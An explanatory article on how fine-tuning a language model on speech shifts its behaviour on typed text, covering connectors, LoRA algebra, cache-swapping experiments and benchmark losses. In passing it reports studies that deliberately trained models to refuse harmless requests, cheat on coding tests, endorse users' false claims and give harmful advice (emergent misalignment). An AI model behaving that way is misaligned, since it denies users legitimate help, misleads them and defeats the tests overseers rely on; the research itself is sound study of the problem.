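# How fine-tuning a language model on one type of input changes its behaviour on others, and how to restrict the update

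## How a text model is made to accept speech or images

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for each piece of text that could come next, given the text so far, then picking one, adding it to the end and repeating. Many such models now also accept speech and images. To build one, developers usually take a finished text model and fine-tune it, which means they continue training its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts) on new examples that contain speech or images. Most of the weights that process these examples also process ordinary text, so fine-tuning on speech can change the model's answers to typed questions.

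Text, speech and images are the *input channels* of such a model. Most developers add a channel in the same way, which *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes. An *encoder*, a network already trained on sound or pictures, turns the raw signal into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A *connector*, which many papers call a modality adapter or projector, converts those vectors into ones that the text model, or *backbone*, can use. Developers then train the connector alone or together with some or all of the backbone.

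### From a spoken question to a row of vectors

Voxtral, a pair of speech models from the French company Mistral, can answer spoken questions directly, and *Voxtral* (2025) describes the steps. Software first converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a table of the energy in 128 frequency bands with 100 columns per second. The encoder, which Mistral took from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, outputs 50 vectors per second, half that rate. It works on 30-second blocks and pads anything shorter, so a three-second question such as "Is the museum open on Mondays?" becomes 1,500 vectors, most of them padding. The connector then merges every four neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves 375.

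Merging saves memory and also affects accuracy. Mistral's team tried rates from 50 down to 6.25 vectors per second. At 6.25, errors in transcribing French rose by more than a percentage point. At 12.5, the rate they chose, the model did slightly better on a set of spoken questions than at 50. They guess that a vector at this rate carries about as much information as a piece of text. In *Granite-speech*, Saon, Dekel and colleagues (2025) chose a similar rate for IBM's models, 10 vectors per second, which comes to 30 vectors for the museum question.

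A tokenizer cuts typed text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token selects one row of an embedding table. In Llama-3.1 8B, a text model from Meta, that table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers each (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*). A connector for this backbone would also have to produce vectors of 4,096 numbers, because they go into the same sequence as the text embeddings. In Granite-speech, the prompt contains a marker where the recording belongs. The software looks up the embeddings for the whole prompt, then puts the connector's vectors in the marker's place. The backbone receives a single sequence of vectors, some from the table and some from the connector. Each place in that sequence is a *token position*, whether it holds a piece of text or a segment of sound.

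The connector's vectors need not resemble the embedding of any word. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) trained only the connector, which was about as simple as possible, with one matrix and a rescaling step before and after it. With this connector between a small Whisper encoder and Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT, the system transcribed clean read speech with 2.98% of words wrong, against 4.05% for Whisper's own text decoder, though the connector had the advantage of training on the same collection of recordings. Their connectors' vectors lay far from every row of the embedding table. A backbone can evidently use such vectors without any change to its weights, at least for transcription, the only speech task they tried. Gemma-3 had already learned to take in images, which may have helped.

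Images are handled the same way. *TLive-Omni* (2026) describes a model for live shopping broadcasts in which each image takes up height/32 times width/32 positions, so a 640 by 480 pixel image fills 300. A small network again maps each vector to the backbone's width.

A few recent models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B cuts sound into 40-millisecond windows and multiplies each by a single matrix to get its vector. Harwath and colleagues found that the first 12 of the model's 48 layers do much of the processing that an encoder would. Google trained the model this way from scratch, so there is no earlier text-only version to compare it with. Later fine-tuning on one type of input could still change its behaviour on the others.

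### Inside the backbone

The backbone is a transformer, a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1 8B). Each layer takes one vector per position and outputs a new one.

Attention is the only part of a layer that carries information between positions, as Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues note in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026). The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier position. It converts these products into positive weights that add up to one, with larger products getting larger weights. It then averages the values using those weights and multiplies the result by one more matrix to get the output. This lets the position from which the model starts its answer draw on values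 that came from the sound of "Mondays".

The feed-forward part of the layer then applies two or three more matrices, with a nonlinear function between them, to each position. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, describes this part as acting on each position "separately and identically".

Each layer also has a single set of query, key and value matrices, which all positions share. The standard design has no special weights for speech inside the backbone. Vectors from the connector and vectors from the embedding table pass through the same matrices in every layer, so if training alters a matrix to suit speech, text passes through the altered matrix too.

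Each position attends only to itself and to earlier ones, so its keys and values stay the same once the model has computed them. The software stores them in a *key-value cache*. For each new word of the answer, the model runs only the newest position through the layers and compares its query with the stored keys. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) explains that long inputs use so much memory because the cache grows with every token, whereas the weights are a fixed set that all tokens share. After the museum question, the cache contains keys and values that the backbone computed from sound, and the text of the answer depends on them.

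After the last layer, one more matrix produces a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. In both Voxtral and the model from *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), this distribution covers only text tokens, regardless of how much of the input is speech.

### Which weights the training changes

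The most cautious option is to train only the connector and keep the backbone frozen. Mistral's team did this for the first pass over their data and found that it helped the model understand speech later. But the connector in the smaller Voxtral has only 25 million of the model's 4.7 billion weights, and a connector alone may be too weak to handle every accent, background noise and tone of voice. *BLSP-KD* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives this limitation as the reason for adapting the backbone as well.

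There is some evidence that training the language model as well as the audio side improves results. Wu, Gaur and colleagues (2023), in *On Decoder-Only Architecture for Speech-to-Text and Large Language Model Integration*, connected speech to a Llama backbone and measured translation from 13 languages into English by BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. The average was 24.0 with the backbone frozen, and rose to 25.5 after they added a small trainable term of 2.1 million weights to its attention matrices. Part of that gain may come from the further 100,000 training steps, during which the audio side also kept learning.

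In *full fine-tuning*, all of the backbone's weights may change. The term that Wu and colleagues added is an instance of *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W as it is and adds a product of two thin matrices beside it. Where the layer used to compute y = Wx, it now computes

y = Wx + BAx.

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and developers choose it to be small. A reduces the vector x to r numbers and B expands those to d numbers again. Training starts with B at zero, so at the outset the added term is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. (Hu and colleagues also multiply the term by a constant, which makes no difference to the argument.)

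Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, such as the query matrix in Llama-3.1 8B, and a rank of 16:

| | Size | Weights that training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, W | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| LoRA, A | 16 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| LoRA, B | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| LoRA, A and B together | | 131,072 |

LoRA trains one weight for every 128 in W, or about 0.8%, but it can still change the model a lot. The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the same size as W, and can shift every entry of W at once. Its low rank restricts the pattern of the shift but not its size.

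LoRA does guarantee that the original model can be recovered by deleting A and B, because W never changed. Some developers merge the two terms into a single matrix W + BA to save computation, and Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers W (apart from rounding error). Granite-speech uses this property by switching the LoRA off whenever a prompt contains no audio, so the unmodified text model handles those prompts.

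The guarantee holds only while the LoRA is off. When it is on, A and B multiply the vector at every position, including text positions, so any answer may change. Wang and colleagues warn that an ordinary LoRA would change the backbone's behaviour "regardless of input modality", so they use Partial LoRA, which applies the added term only at the token positions of one input channel.

### How training measures error

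Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For language models this is usually next-token *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. For example, if the correct token is *no* and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At a probability of 0.8 the loss is 0.22, and at 1 it is zero.

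Sometimes the target is a whole distribution rather than one correct word. This happens in *distillation*, where one model, the *teacher*, supplies a distribution and another, the *student*, learns to match it. Teacher and student can also be two passes through one model: in the system of Wang and colleagues the backbone receives a typed transcript in the teacher pass and the speech itself in the student pass. The usual measure of the mismatch is the *KL divergence*, which for a teacher distribution p and a student distribution q is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the vocabulary. Let the teacher give *no* 0.8 and *yes* 0.2, and let the student give each 0.5. Then the divergence is

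0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric (swapping teacher and student gives 0.22). Cross-entropy on the answer *no* is lowest when the model is certain of *no*, whereas the KL divergence is lowest when the student, like the teacher, gives *yes* a probability of 0.2.

Wang and colleagues write their loss as −Σ p ln q, the cross-entropy against the teacher's full distribution. In the example this is 0.69, the sum of the divergence, 0.19, and a term of 0.50 that depends only on the teacher. As long as the teacher's distribution stays fixed, the second term does not affect what the student learns.

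### A change that the training loss does not record

Suppose a backbone assigns a probability of 0.8 to *no* and 0.2 to *yes* when the museum question is typed, but 0.5 to each when it is spoken. A developer trains it with an ordinary LoRA on thousands of spoken questions and nothing else. The probability of *no* for the spoken question rises to 0.8, and the loss on that question falls from 0.69 to 0.22. But the probabilities for the typed question shift to 0.6 for *no* and 0.4 for *yes*. The training log doesn't show this shift because the loss included no typed questions, and a validation set of spoken questions wouldn't show it either. Even testing the typed question might not reveal it if only the likelier word were scored, because that word is still *no*. The KL divergence between the original and new typed distributions does show the change, with a value of 0.09.

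*Drift* here means any change in a model's output distribution on inputs that the training was not meant to affect, including harmless changes and improvements. *Catastrophic forgetting* is a severe form of drift in which the model loses much of its earlier abilities after training on new data.

Developers of speech models routinely take precautions against forgetting. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026) keeps the backbone frozen to protect the model's reasoning. *NAVER LABS System Re-implementation for the IWSLT 2026 Instruction-Following Task* (2026) trains a LoRA on the backbone, but follows each batch of speech with a batch of text-only examples. Mistral also kept ordinary text in Voxtral's training data. Mixing in text this way, called *replay*, puts text examples back into the loss, but only the kinds the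 developer included.

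## How an update learned from speech reaches text

One weight matrix is enough to show how training on speech changes the output for text. Take a matrix W that turns an input vector x into an output y = Wx, and suppose that training processes a single speech vector, x_s. Backpropagation, the procedure that traces the loss back through the network, gives this layer a vector g. Each entry of g is the rate at which the loss rises as the matching entry of y rises. The gradient for W is then g x_sᵀ, a matrix of the same size as W in which the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of g times the j-th number of x_s. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, derive this for a squared-error loss and point out that cross-entropy changes only the value of g. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces W with

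W − η g x_sᵀ.

For a text vector x_t, the output of the layer goes from Wx_t to

Wx_t − η g (x_s · x_t),

because x_sᵀ times x_t is just the dot product of the two vectors. The text output moves along the same line as the speech output, and the dot product determines how far.

Suppose both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.3, with η = 0.1 and g = (2, −1). The output for speech moves by −0.1 × (2, −1) = (−0.2, 0.1). The output for text moves by 0.3 times as much, (−0.06, 0.03). If the dot product were zero, the output for text would not change, and if it were negative, the output for text would move in the opposite direction.

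The speech update can lower or raise the loss on text. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the usual first-order test, which takes the dot product of the gradient that training subtracts from the weights and the gradient of an older task's loss. A small step raises the older task's loss if the dot product is negative and lowers it if the dot product is positive. For this one layer, the change in the text loss is −η (g · g_t)(x_s · x_t), where g_t is the vector that backpropagation would give for the text example. The text loss falls by 0.03 if g_t is (1, 1) and rises by 0.09 if g_t is (−1, 1). Training computes g from the speech example without using g_t, so nothing in the training favours updates that avoid raising the text loss.

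The formula describes plain gradient descent on a layer whose inputs stay fixed. Most developers of language models use Adam or one of its variants, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so the actual step is not exactly a multiple of g x_sᵀ. In a deep network, changes to the lower layers also change the text vectors that reach the layers above.

### Why a low rank does not protect text

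The term that LoRA adds, BAx, changes a layer's output whenever it is not zero, whether the input x comes from speech or text.

With a small rank, the update would have little effect on most text if the text's input vectors pointed in random directions. If the input has 4,096 numbers and the rank is 16, Ax is zero along at least 4,080 independent directions. A random vector would have on average 16/4,096 of its squared length, about 0.4%, in the remaining 16 directions. That is about 6% of its length, so the shift would be small.

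But A starts out random, so a speech vector also has only about 0.4% of its squared length in those directions, and training compensates by making B larger. The shift in the text output therefore has to be judged relative to the shift in the speech output. *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning* (2026) proves that if A stays fixed, a small gradient step on B moves the output for a speech vector x_s by −η‖Ax_s‖²g, where ‖Ax_s‖² is the squared length of Ax_s. The same algebra gives a shift of −η(Ax_s · Ax_t)g for a text vector x_t. Both formulas hold exactly for LoRA's first step, because the gradient for A contains B as a factor and B is still zero.

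If A consists of independent Gaussian random numbers, the text shift in the example is on average 0.3 times the speech shift. At rank 16, individual draws of A scatter around that figure by roughly 0.25. A text vector at right angles to x_s, which a step on the full matrix W would not shift, therefore typically shifts about a quarter as far as the speech vector, in either direction. A lower rank makes the effect on text less predictable but does not change its average.

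A also changes in later steps. Each step on a speech vector adds a multiple of that vector to every row of A, so A responds more and more to inputs that resemble speech. The 0.4% figure would then be a reasonable estimate only if text vectors pointed in random directions relative to speech vectors, but activations in a trained network are not random.

In *LoRA-Null*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) state that to preserve old behaviour, BAx, the change LoRA makes to a layer's output, must be close to zero for the inputs that represent that behaviour. Ordinary LoRA does not enforce this. When they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics, its score on a set of factual questions fell from 18.83 to 3.16 with full fine-tuning and to 1.16 with LoRA, which had about 5% as many trainable weights. After training on code, the score was 3.74 with full fine-tuning and 8.07 with LoRA. These experiments used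 only text, but they show that a low-rank update can do as much damage outside its training data as a full one.

A smaller rank does not reliably help either. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained a small text model on five tasks in sequence and measured how much accuracy it lost on earlier ones. It lost 8.8 points at rank 4, 11.1 at rank 8 and 10.8 at rank 16, with only three runs at each rank.

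The single-layer dot-product formula explains how one step on speech can change a model's behaviour on text, but it doesn't predict how much the model will have forgotten after thousands of steps. In Steele's experiments on artificial tasks, forgetting increased as the gradient directions of two tasks moved apart, the reverse of what the formula suggests. On image classification, the raw correlation had the expected sign, though Steele attributes that to some tasks being harder than others.

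### How close speech and text come inside the backbone

Developers train a connector so that the backbone can treat a spoken question like the same question typed. This is a reason to expect speech vectors to be near the vectors of matching text at least somewhere in the network, though not necessarily at the input. Kielian and colleagues found that their connectors' vectors were far from every row of the embedding table.

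In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked at the layers above. They attached a Whisper encoder and a two-layer connector to each of four backbones, and trained one version of each with full fine-tuning and another with LoRA. They then gave the eight models the same questions in speech and in text. For each layer, they averaged the vectors over all positions of the question and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is their dot product after scaling both to length 1. In all eight models, the similarity rose with depth. It also rose in every layer as training progressed.

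Other models behave differently. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cosine similarity between speech and text falls with depth in Microsoft's Phi-4-MM. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found strong alignment in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o but only weak alignment in Qwen2-Audio. It used centered kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities within one set of vectors with the pattern within another. Rotating one whole set leaves the score unchanged, so the score can be high even when the dot products between speech and text vectors are zero. It is therefore weaker evidence than cosine similarity of how an update spreads.

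More direct evidence comes from models that have no connector. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied backbones that receive speech as discrete units, each with its own row in the embedding table, and that train on sentences switching between speech and text. For each spoken word, they ranked a bank of written words by cosine similarity to the model's internal vectors for the sound. In one Llama-based model, the matching written word ranked in the top ten, at some layer and some position within the spoken word, for 68% of words in short synthetic sentences and 40% in natural recordings, although the model had not been trained to transcribe.

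Many text vectors therefore probably overlap with the speech vectors that shaped the update, but this is an inference, because none of these studies measured how strongly the learned weight change acts on text. The overlap may not reflect shared meaning. If all the vectors in a layer share a large component, that component alone makes x_s · x_t positive, and part of the update then affects text too. A developer could measure how strongly the update acts on text by comparing the length of BAx at the positions of typed prompts with its length at speech positions.

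### Positions that spoken and typed prompts share

The backbone receives a spoken question as part of a longer sequence. The sequence usually begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant." The user's turn follows, with the vectors for the sound between an opening and a closing marker. Another marker then opens the assistant's turn, which contains the answer. The fixed markers make up the *chat template*. If the user types the question, vectors for the text replace those for the sound, and the rest of the sequence stays the same.

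Training on spoken questions also trains the model at text positions. The gradient for a matrix is a sum of terms g xᵀ, one for each position in the sequence. Even if the loss counts only the words of the answer, it depends on the keys and values at earlier positions, so backpropagation reaches those positions too. Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025) note in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* that in the forward pass of models that accept images, ordinary LoRA likewise adds its term at every position, including system text, user text and output.

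The two channels can overlap completely at these shared positions. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so everything before the question has exactly the same vectors in a spoken prompt as in a typed one, and the factor of 0.3 in the example becomes 1 there. The markers after the question start from the same embeddings in both cases, but their vectors then diverge because they attend to a spoken question in one case and a typed one in the other. The answer is also text, so a model that learns from speech data to reply in one short sentence learns this at positions that hold ordinary words, with the same weights that produce its replies to typed questions.

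The change at a shared position then reaches later positions through its keys and values. There is a hint that the query, key and value matrices matter in speech training. *Subspace Control* (2026) describes fine-tuning GLM-4-Voice, a model that handles both text and audio, on sequences that mix the two, with a second objective as a constraint. The two objectives conflicted mostly in these matrices.

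Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which token positions a learned habit depends on in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned 120 versions of two text models, each under one of 15 system prompts, on habits such as mentioning goblins in every answer or cheating on coding tests. Some habits stayed confined to the system prompt used in training, while others spread to all the prompts. They then ran the goblin and cheating models with the internal vectors at one layer and selected positions replaced by those of the original model. Replacing the vectors at the system prompt did most to weaken the confined habits, while replacing those at the markers that open the assistant's turn did most to weaken the habits that had spread.

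Those markers come before every answer, whether the question was spoken or typed. If training on speech ties a habit to them, the habit could be expected to appear after typed questions too, though Zhao and colleagues used no speech.

### Swapping caches between the original and the fine-tuned model

Loos and Eberle (2026) tested this route in more detail in *KV-Cache Patching*. Fine-tuning can change an answer in two ways. The new weights can change how the model generates the answer's words, or they can change how it processes the prompt, which alters the keys and values the answer draws on. To separate these effects, Loos and Eberle had one model generate the answer using a key-value cache that another had computed.

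They used three text models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained a rank-32 LoRA for each of 12 tasks:

- Four tasks taught conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer.
- Four taught dispositions. Three used bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The fourth taught the model to endorse users' false claims.
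- Four taught capabilities: extracting shipping records in a fixed format, parsing sentences into a formal notation, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

They swapped caches in both directions, covering either the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt plus the answer so far. They sampled between 860 and 3,000 answers for each combination.

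Whether a model followed a learned convention depended mostly on which model had produced the cache. The original model, with its weights unchanged, answered in German or refused harmless requests when it wrote from the fine-tuned model's cache. A fine-tuned model writing from the original's cache mostly lost its habit. However, the original Qwen2.5 wrote in lowercase only about 48% of the time from the fine-tuned cache, and the fine-tuned Llama still reasoned step by step from the original's cache, though it had done so to some extent before fine-tuning.

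Dispositions also transferred to a large degree, but often only when the swap included the whole prompt or the answer. The Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of test questions, while the original model gave none. When the original model generated its answers using the fine-tuned model's full cache, it gave misaligned answers to 4.8%.

The capabilities depended mostly on the fine-tuned weights, not the cache. With a fine-tuned model's cache, the original model still could not extract records or parse sentences, and the cache helped only partly with phonetic transcription. The fine-tuned models kept most of their skill when they used the original's cache for the prompt. When the original also supplied the cache for the answer, record extraction and parsing got worse, and 17% to 41% of parsing answers collapsed into repetition. Loos and Eberle note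 that these results fit earlier work on designs such as Activated LoRA, whose added weights become active only after the prompt and can reuse the original model's cache for it.

They also extended the swap one token at a time, using KL divergence to track whether the next-token distributions were closer to the original model's or the fine-tuned model's. For conventions and dispositions, the distributions moved in jumps, mostly at a few tokens of the system prompt and the chat template that were identical in every training example. The user's question usually made little difference. The clearest case was Qwen3.5, which had no system prompt. With the fine-tuned cache in place up to the end of the question, the original model's distributions had moved only 2% to 17% of the way towards the fine-tuned model's. Almost all of the remaining shift came from the nine template tokens between the question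 and the answer.

The training recipe changes part of this picture. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5 to answer in German at several learning rates, then had it write over the original model's cache for all but the last token of the prompt:

| Training | Learning rate | Answers still in German |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | about 0% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000001 | about 0% |
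| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 60–62% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 97% |

At higher learning rates the model depends less on its own cache, and full fine-tuning behaves like LoRA at roughly eight times the learning rate. When given the LoRA model's cache, the original model still answered in German 78% to 97% of the time at every rate in this range. With the cache from full fine-tuning at the highest rate, it did so only 21% of the time, so in that case most of the habit came from the weights used during the answer. Rank mattered only at higher rates. At a rate of 0.00005, 10% to 17% of answers stayed German for ranks up to 8, compared with 65% at rank 512.

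Restoring the prompt's cache would therefore be an unreliable fix for a heavily trained model. All 12 tasks were also narrow and text-only, and the models had at most 8 billion weights. The structure of the problem still carries over to speech, because a speech dataset also repeats the same template in every example.

Loos and Eberle connect their results with the *piggyback hypothesis*, which they credit to an earlier 2026 paper by Zhao, Wu and colleagues. As they describe it, the hypothesis is that emergent misalignment reaches questions outside the training subject through the cache. Zhao and Wu's group replaced a misaligned model's cache at all positions before the user's question with the original model's, and the model behaved well again. The same replacement made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones. The group also reduced the unwanted spread by penalising changes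 to the keys and values at template positions during training.

Fine-tuning can also shift a model's internal vectors on text with no chat template. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. They averaged the difference in internal vectors over 10,000 samples and added a multiple of this average to the fine-tuned model's vectors while it generated text. The output then resembled the training data: a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe. They suspect the models overfit to whatever all the training examples have in common. Removing the average shift improved performance on unrelated text. In a dataset of spoken questions, the common element could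 be the presence of sound or a uniform style of answer, but they did not test this.

### Why the training loss does not reveal the change

In the museum example, the loss covered only spoken questions, so it did not measure the shift in the typed answer. More generally, two settings of the weights that give the same probabilities after every spoken prompt have the same loss, even if their probabilities after typed prompts differ.

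In the single-layer example, let x_s be (1, 0) and x_t be (0.3, 0.95), which again have a dot product of 0.3. Adding to W any matrix whose first column is zero leaves the speech output unchanged, but the second column can change the text output by any amount. A real dataset contains so many speech vectors that any change to W may affect some speech output. Some directions will still have small components in the speech vectors and large ones in the text vectors, and changing W along those directions has little effect on the speech loss.

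Each step of plain gradient descent on this layer is a multiple of x_sᵀ, so it would not move the weights along a completely free direction. The text output still changes because the text input overlaps with x_s. If the batches also contained typed questions, a step that made their answers worse would raise their loss, and later steps would counteract the change. When the batches contain only speech, an error in the typed answers produces no gradient, so it can grow throughout training.

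The training log measures how well the model predicts written answers after a spoken prompt. Because the answers are text, a developer may mistake a steady fall in cross-entropy for a sign that the model still handles typed prompts well. A lower learning rate or a penalty on large weights limits how far the weights move, but neither shows how the model's answers to typed prompts have changed.

The first-order test from the beginning of this section needs text examples to compute the gradient of the text loss, and any other check on text behaviour also requires running typed prompts through the model. Including a typed prompt in the training step is not always enough. In some distillation set-ups, the typed pass serves only as a live teacher that shares the weights being trained, so the loss compares two outputs that can both change.

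## What has been measured: lost abilities, altered refusals and how to detect them

After training on speech, a model may answer typed questions about as well as before, or it may fail nearly every test of that ability. Much depends on whether the training data includes text-only examples. The clearest comparison comes from *VoiceTextBlender* (Peng, Puvvada et al., 2024), which fine-tuned a Gemma backbone of 2.5 billion parameters on written conversations and then added speech.

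They trained the speech encoder and connector in full and adapted the backbone with a rank-32 LoRA. Most of the speech data was about 85,000 hours of recordings to transcribe or translate. The rest was questions about recordings, plus written instructions in which synthetic speech replaced some or all of the sentences. Only the main version's training data included text-only conversations, which made up 15% of the samples.

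The table gives the percentage of typed questions answered correctly in four tests. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, IFEval contains instructions that a program can check (such as a minimum number of words), BBH tests reasoning, and MMLU tests knowledge with four options per question. The last column gives the percentage of words transcribed incorrectly from English speech.

| Version | GSM8K | IFEval | BBH | MMLU | Speech errors |
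|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original backbone | 24.8 | 20.9 | 33.2 | 35.5 | – |
| LoRA, speech and text data | 23.6 | 22.4 | 30.0 | 34.8 | 7.90 |
| LoRA, speech data only | 2.4 | 12.9 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 7.83 |
| Frozen backbone, speech data only | 24.8 | 20.9 | 33.2 | 35.5 | 9.96 |
| Frozen for 100,000 steps, then LoRA for 15,000 | 6.8 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 25.9 | 8.92 |

The LoRA model trained without text-only conversations scored close to zero on GSM8K and BBH and no better than chance on MMLU. Its speech results were as good as those of the jointly trained model, so a developer who tested only speech could not have told the two apart. Every answer and most of the instructions in the speech data were written text, but this did not preserve the model's performance on fully typed prompts.

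The near-zero BBH score probably overstates the loss of reasoning. Many BBH questions offer only two possible answers, so guessing would score far above 0.2%. The adapted model had probably stopped giving answers in the form the scoring program looks for. Peng and colleagues saw similar behaviour in SALMONN, an earlier speech model, which tended to transcribe a spoken instruction instead of following it. Format is less likely to explain the GSM8K result, because the scoring was lenient about how the model wrote its answer. The original backbone scored only about ten points above chance on MMLU, which left little room for a larger drop.

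Freezing the backbone necessarily left its text scores unchanged, but the model was much worse at answering questions about recordings. It scored 0.121 on a spoken version of the reading test SQuAD 2.0, against 0.684 for joint training. Training the backbone with LoRA for a final 15,000 steps improved the speech results but lowered its MMLU score almost to chance, so a short period of speech training was enough to cause much of the loss in text ability.

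### How the losses develop during training

Tan, Inaguma and colleagues (*SSR*, 2024) compared full fine-tuning and LoRA over the course of training. They trained a connector for Llama 3 to produce one vector per transcript token, close to that token's embedding. They then froze the connector and trained Llama 3 to predict transcripts, using about 50,000 hours of English speech.

With full fine-tuning, the model soon became better at choosing the right ending for a spoken story, but its MMLU score fell sharply. With a rank-256 LoRA, the model improved only to a limited extent on the stories, and its MMLU score fell more slowly but kept falling. How well LoRA appears to preserve text abilities therefore depends on when training stops.

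Tan and colleagues also tried replay, drawing half of the training examples from ordinary text. After 5,000 updates, the MMLU score had fallen only from 65.3% to 63.1%. The error rate in transcribing clean speech fell from 6.5% to 5.7%, and accuracy on the spoken stories rose by about one point.

However, the same model's accuracy fell much further on a version of MMLU with spoken questions and written options, from 61.7% to 48.1%, or from 66.5% to 56.3% when the prompt included five worked examples. The training data contained speech to transcribe and text to continue, but no prompts that combined speech and text in this way. A developer who checked only typed MMLU would have seen a two-point loss and missed the loss of more than ten points on the spoken version.

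### Separating lost text ability from poor handling of speech

A speech model can answer spoken questions badly because training has damaged the backbone, or because the backbone interprets the connector's vectors poorly. Xiang and colleagues tried to measure these two effects separately with the eight models described earlier, half trained with full fine-tuning and half with LoRA. The training set contained 637,283 synthetic spoken questions with written answers. They reported an average decline of 25%, of which they attributed 8.79% to fine-tuning and 16.46% to poor alignment of speech with text.

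These figures are percentage points. Each model's overall score is the plain average of its results on five parts of VoiceBench, a collection of tests for voice assistants, and the study averages these scores over the eight models. The original backbones averaged 69.31. After two passes through the training data, the adapted models averaged 60.52 on typed questions and 44.06 on spoken ones. The total decline of about 25 points is 36% of the original score.

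The baseline that reproduces Xiang and colleagues' 8.79 is the average score of a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the spoken question and the original backbone answers the transcript. They describe it instead as the original backbone's performance on text. Whisper's mistakes lower the baseline, so the true loss on typed questions is probably larger. One sign of this is that the LoRA version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 71.7 on typed questions early in training, well above its supposed baseline of 65.8.

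The average of 8.79 also combines two very different results. Full fine-tuning cost about 14 points on typed questions and LoRA about 3, yet both kinds of model scored 44 on speech. Averaging over the four backbones for each part of the test gives:

| Test | Original backbone, through Whisper | Full fine-tuning, typed | LoRA, typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (refusing harmful requests) | 98.0 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
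| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 63.3 | 21.2 | 45.5 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 71.8 | 67.0 | 80.3 |
| MMSU (knowledge across subjects) | 58.3 | 46.4 | 59.3 |
| SD-QA (short factual questions) | 55.1 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Average | 69.3 | 55.2 | 65.9 |

The largest loss by far was in following instructions. Xiang and colleagues had rewritten their training answers to sound like natural conversation, and a model trained on such answers may well fail to follow a request for three paragraphs or a particular format. If so, much of the loss on IFEval is a change in response style learned from the written answers in the speech data.

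Much of the damage from full fine-tuning came early. Llama-3.1-8B's typed score fell from a baseline of 72.4 to 55.1 in the first 2,000 steps, then only to 53.6 by step 10,000. With LoRA, the same model's score stayed between 71 and 73 throughout. Both methods used the same peak learning rate, at which full fine-tuning is more aggressive than LoRA according to Loos and Eberle's comparison, so full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have reduced the score less.

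### Training on text can change the handling of speech

Drift also occurs in the other direction. Suppose a bank wants a speech recogniser to learn its product names. The bank has plenty of documents but no transcribed calls, so a developer fine-tunes the backbone on text alone. But the connector was trained to produce vectors for the original backbone, and the fine-tuned backbone may process them differently.

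Carofilis, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) report in *Text-only adaptation in LLM-based ASR through text denoising* that ordinary fine-tuning on text from a new field often disrupts the match between connector and backbone, which makes speech recognition worse. To prevent this, they trained the backbone to repair deliberately garbled transcripts, on the theory that it reads the connector's output as a kind of garbled text. They also included recordings from the original field in each batch, and error rates rose several-fold when they left these out.

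Those measurements are unreliable. The group later found errors in its experiments and gaps in its test sets, so it reran everything and published a revised paper at Interspeech in 2026. The group still gives the same general warning in its more recent work.

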